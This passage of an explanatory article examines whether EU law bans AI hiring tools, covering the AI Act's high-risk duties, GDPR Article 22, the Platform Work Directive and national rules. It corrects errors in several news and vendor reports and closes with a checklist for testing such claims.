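Internal assessment spares the vendor an outside certifier's fee and waiting time, but the vendor must still test and document the system. The Act lets small firms use simplified technical documentation and requires quality management systems to be proportionate to the provider's size, so the study's figures may be too high for a very small company. Member states should also have regulatory sandboxes running by August 2027, in which companies can develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. The Article 6(3) exception helps vendors of scheduling or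 licence-checking software, but not those whose products rank people. The postponement gives everyone sixteen more months to prepare but doesn't remove any of the costs.

The burden could well drive out a vendor whose only product is a cheap ranking tool and may leave the market to fewer, larger companies. That would be a serious barrier to entry, but the retailer could still buy a ranker from one of the remaining vendors. No one knows how many small vendors will leave, since none has yet had to meet the duties.

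## Where the belief in a ban comes from, and how to check such a claim

No survey appears to have measured how many people think the AI Act bans AI in hiring. The nearest figures are about how many companies use AI. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an October 2026 Eurobarometer survey of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in the EU, in which 42% already used AI or algorithmic management, meaning software that does part of a manager's job. Those companies evidently do not act as if the law forbade it. Still, the law firm Seyfarth denied the belief under the heading "AI Is Not Banned", and suggested that the Act's long list of prohibited activities contributes to it.

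Newsletters, vendors' guides and news reports show how the mistake arises. Some confuse the Act's categories, others give the wrong fine or date, and others mix the Act up with laws that do restrict automated hiring.

### "High-risk" read as "illegal"

Simona, in *Knock-down for "HR using AI models"*, a careers newsletter from about January 2026, wrote that HR departments "are illegally using AI models" to pick the winner among applicants. She also invited readers to report the illegal use of "forbidden or high-risk AI models", as if the two were much the same. Employers could not have breached the Act's high-risk duties in January 2026, because those duties had not started under either the old timetable or the new one. Picking candidates with AI was not in itself an offence, though a particular employer might have been breaking data protection law or using a tool that Article 5 bans.

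Headlines phrased as questions can also suggest a ban to people who read no further. On 5 June 2026 the job board College Recruiter published *Are AI-powered CV ranking systems on job boards about to become illegal* (2026), in which all six contributors answered no, with conditions. One wrote that "high-risk" "doesn't mean banned", and another that such systems "are not being outlawed". *Does the EU AI Act make job seeker scoring ranking match* (2026), published on the same site ten days earlier, asked a similar question and also answered that the law "does not ban AI in hiring".

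A third piece, College Recruiter's *Under the EU AI Act, algorithmic scoring is legal* (14 June 2026), is harder to dismiss. It accepted that scoring is lawful but argued that "virtually all" employers and recruitment technology companies in the EU use it in a way that will become illegal. It relied on remarks from consultants and company founders. The most specific came from the head of a compliance firm, who said that more than half of the recruitment companies the firm had worked with that year had no documented mechanism for human oversight. Companies that hire a compliance firm are not a representative sample, and those that have not yet prepared can still do so before the duty begins.

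The 14 June piece also contains two errors. College Recruiter gave August 2027 as the date for full effect, although a consultant quoted later in the piece gave the correct date, December 2027. Another contributor warned of fines of up to 6% of turnover, which was the top rate in the Commission's 2021 proposal but is not in the final Act.

### The wrong fine

The recruitment software vendor Pin opened a guide from about March 2026 by saying that nearly every AI recruiting tool is high-risk, "with fines reaching EUR 35 million or 7%" of turnover. That is the maximum for prohibited practices. Pin gives the correct, lower maximum for high-risk duties in a penalty table further down the page.

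Law firms make the same mistake. In May 2025 Greenberg Traurig told employers that they could face fines of up to €35 million or 7% under the Act, without adding that these fines apply only to prohibited practices. The statement is true, since an employer that used emotion recognition could face that fine. But the firm was writing about recruitment tools in general, so a reader may reasonably conclude that a CV ranker is banned.

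### The EURES article

The most official-looking example is EURES's *Jobseekers know your rights in the age of AI hiring* (2026), published on 27 August on the EU's job-mobility portal. Its named authors are the European Labour Authority and the Commission's employment department. It begins with a jobseeker from Vienna who felt "dehumanised" by an AI interviewer that kept interrupting, and then lists what the AI Act requires. The list is right that AI for employment decisions is generally high-risk, that employers have duties as well as providers, and that companies outside the EU can be covered. Three other statements in the list do not match the law.

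According to EURES, a qualified person must be involved before a hiring decision by AI can become final. The AI Act contains no such rule. Its human oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not require a person to make or confirm each decision. Lawmakers did write an explicit confirmation requirement for remote biometric identification systems. Under Article 14(5), at least two people must generally verify a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no equivalent requirement for hiring tools. Article 26(11) also refers to high-risk systems that "make decisions" about people, which would be odd wording if the Act allowed them only to advise. The EURES statement fits the GDPR somewhat better, although it leaves out exceptions in that law.

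EURES also wrote that the Act bans using AI to infer "emotions, stress levels or personality traits" and give people numerical scores. This is right for emotions and stress only if the software infers them from biometric data and no medical or safety exception applies. The score is irrelevant, since software that labelled a candidate "anxious" without a number would break the same rule.

Article 5 mentions personality only in the bans on social scoring and crime prediction, and neither ban stops an employer from using AI to score an ordinary personality questionnaire. Annex III point 4(b) also classes using AI to allocate tasks by "personal traits" as high-risk, which makes it subject to conditions. Lawmakers would not have set conditions for a practice they had already banned.

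EURES may have merged the bans on emotion recognition and social scoring. The recruitment vendor HeroHunt had already described the emotion recognition ban too broadly in *Recruiting under the EU AI Act*, a guide from about January 2026. It explained the ban as a response to algorithms that claim to judge a person's "mood or character" from face or voice.

The last of the three statements is that companies using AI for employment decisions had to check for bias, keep technical records and ensure human oversight from 2 August 2026. By the time EURES published this, the Digital Omnibus on AI had been in force for a month and had moved those duties to 2 December 2027. Some new rules did start on 2 August, which may be partly why the old date was still being repeated. According to DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* (2026), the Commission confirmed on 31 July that it would begin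 enforcing the transparency requirements in Article 50 from 2 August. For employers, these requirements mainly cover matters such as labelling deepfakes, not checking a CV ranker for bias.

The article's list of jobseekers' rights has similar problems. EURES told candidates they have a right not to have AI analyse their facial expressions, tone of voice or body language in an interview. The Act's prohibition is narrower and covers using AI to infer emotions from these cues. The right to ask for human review exists under the GDPR, for decisions that software takes alone. The AI Act gives a rejected candidate only a right to an explanation, and not before December 2027.

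A disclaimer at the foot of the page states that EURES articles are meant to "stimulate discussion and debate" and do not necessarily reflect the view of the European Labour Authority or the Commission. Outlets that repeated the article's claims left this disclaimer out. The next day The Brussels Times repeated all three statements and said the European Commission had noted them "in a statement". Later SocialTalent's *Do the EU's New AI Hiring Rules Ask More Than Good Interviewing* presented the August date as "EURES guidance", which it had taken from a report by the Romanian news site Informat.ro. Someone who found the claim in all these places might count them as separate sources, but they all go back to one short article.

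### The GDPR's limit on automated rejection

The belief in a ban has its best support in Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 names "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. An employer whose software rejects applicants while no human looks at them therefore needs one of three exceptions:

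- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An employer that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the software uses sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

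Consent is a weak basis in recruitment because the GDPR requires people to give it freely, and an applicant who fears losing the job by refusing can hardly consent freely. The contract exception is more promising. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities gave the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications, for which fully automated sifting may be necessary to produce a shortlist. An employer with forty applicants could not easily make the same argument. So the claim that software may never reject a candidate on its own is too simple, even under the GDPR.

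An employer also cannot escape Article 22 just by having a person approve the result. In the SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the agency could deny having made a decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person concerned never invokes it.

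The judgment is about credit, but its reasoning also fits hiring well. The law firm Ropes & Gray imagines a tool that scores 500 CVs overnight and gives a manager the ten with the highest scores. The manager glances at the list and invites all ten, so software alone appears to have rejected the other 490. If an outside vendor calculated the scores, SCHUFA suggests that the vendor may also have made an automated decision. The position changes if recruiters read a good share of the lower-ranked applications and sometimes overrule the tool. How much they must read is unsettled, and courts will have to look at what recruiters actually do.

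Real human assessment can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not stop a ranking tool from being high-risk under the AI Act. Thomson Reuters' *Workplace AI* (2026) draws the same distinction.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR in a separate package on data rules. The new text would list when fully automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it, which would help employers. The Digital Omnibus on AI did not settle this, because it amended the AI Act. Aloisi and De Stefano, writing on 30 November 2026, still count the GDPR's safeguards on certain automated decisions among workers' existing protections. But the proposal may have changed the exact wording, so anyone relying on it should check the current consolidated GDPR.

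### Platform work

The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, protects people who work through digital labour platforms, such as food couriers and drivers who get their jobs from an app. It covers automated monitoring systems and automated decision-making systems, whether or not they use AI. Its definition of automated decision-making systems expressly includes those that affect recruitment.

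Article 7 of the Directive forbids platforms from using such systems to process data about a person's emotional or psychological state, or their private conversations. The rule applies from the start of the recruitment or selection procedure. It is stricter than the AI Act's ban because it does not depend on biometric data. A delivery platform that inferred an applicant's mood from written messages would breach it, even though Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act does not cover text. Platforms must also tell applicants about the automated systems they use in selection.

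Even this Directive does not require a human to make hiring decisions, but it does require, under Article 10, that a human make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account or contract.

It also does not apply to a supermarket that recruits cashiers, since a supermarket is not a digital labour platform. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass that law, and on that date the Commission was still urging them to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times article *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). A claim about a courier's rights therefore has to be checked country by country.

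### Stricter national rules

Article 2(11) of the AI Act lets member states protect workers more strongly than the Act does, so a claim that a tool is forbidden may be true in one country. In Germany, for example, section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the works council (the body that employees elect to represent them) a say over technical devices designed to monitor staff. An employer therefore needs the council's agreement, or a ruling from a conciliation board, before using software that rates performance. German law also requires the council's consent to guidelines for selecting new staff, including those an employer draws up with AI.

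These rules give employees a veto or a bargaining position, which they can use to block a product in one company while a competitor uses it lawfully. The rules are not evidence for a general claim about "the EU".

### Proposals reported as law

On 17 December 2025 the European Parliament asked for rules closer to those many people think the law already contains. Its resolution, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), recommends that decisions to start or end employment "should always be taken by a human being". It also recommends a ban on processing data about workers' emotional, psychological or neurological states. That ban would extend to recruitment and would not be limited to inferences from biometric data. The first recommendation is evidence against the EURES article, because if the AI Act already reserved hiring decisions for humans,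 Parliament would hardly have needed to ask for that rule eighteen months after the Act was signed.

The resolution is not binding. *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that members removed a call for a legislative initiative after opposition led by the centre-right European People's Party. In the published text, Parliament still asks the Commission for "a proposal" after an impact assessment, so it is unclear how firm a commitment Parliament wanted.

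Most of the coverage got the status right in the body text. The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament demands protections against algorithmic management at work* (2025) describes recommendations throughout. But the summary at the top of Informat.ro's *European Parliament calls for new rules to protect workers from algorithmic management* (2025) states that decisions on hiring, firing, pay or sanctions "cannot be made solely by algorithms", and only the report below makes clear that Parliament was asking for this. The European Conservative's *Brussels Targets Workplace AI With New Rules for 2026* also announces rules in its headline, but the article reports on a consultation.

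The Commission has since moved towards proposing a Quality Jobs Act, which may include a chapter on algorithmic management. In July 2026 it opened a second round of consultation with trade unions and employers' organisations (*Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). The round closed on 28 September. The topics include making automated decisions more transparent and protecting employees from excessive monitoring. The Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several separate instruments, according to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (2026). It also might not propose new measures in every area, according to Pape's briefing for members of the European Parliament, *Towards a quality jobs act* (2026).

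Aloisi and De Stefano report that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. It does not appear to have done so by 5 December. When it does, the press will probably report new rules for AI at work, but Parliament and the Council will still have to agree on a text, and member states will need time to apply it.

### How to check a claim

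Five questions are usually enough to test a statement that EU law bans a hiring tool.

1. **Which law?** The claim should name one. The AI Act and the GDPR apply directly, a directive needs national law, and a parliamentary resolution or a consultation creates no duties for employers.
2. **Which article?** A ban under the AI Act must come from Article 5. If the writer cites Annex III or the term "high-risk", the tool is lawful under conditions. A threatened fine of 7% also points to Article 5, so the writer should be able to say which ban applies.
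3. **Which practice?** "AI in interviews" is too vague. The claim has to specify what the tool infers, from what data and for what purpose, because Article 5 treats a voice recording and a questionnaire differently.
4. **From what date?** A page from before 24 July 2026 may give a deadline that was correct at the time. The consolidated law on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, is a better guide than a recent news report.
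5. **Does the software decide alone?** If it does, Article 22 of the GDPR may forbid the decision today, whatever the AI Act allows. If a person decides, it matters whether they really assess the applicants or only approve a list.

The January newsletter's claim that HR departments illegally use AI to pick winners fails most of this test. The 7% fine in the heading is for breaches of Article 5, but choosing among applicants falls under Annex III, and the duties for that use had not yet taken effect. An employer whose software rejected everyone else without any human involvement could still be acting illegally, but under the GDPR.
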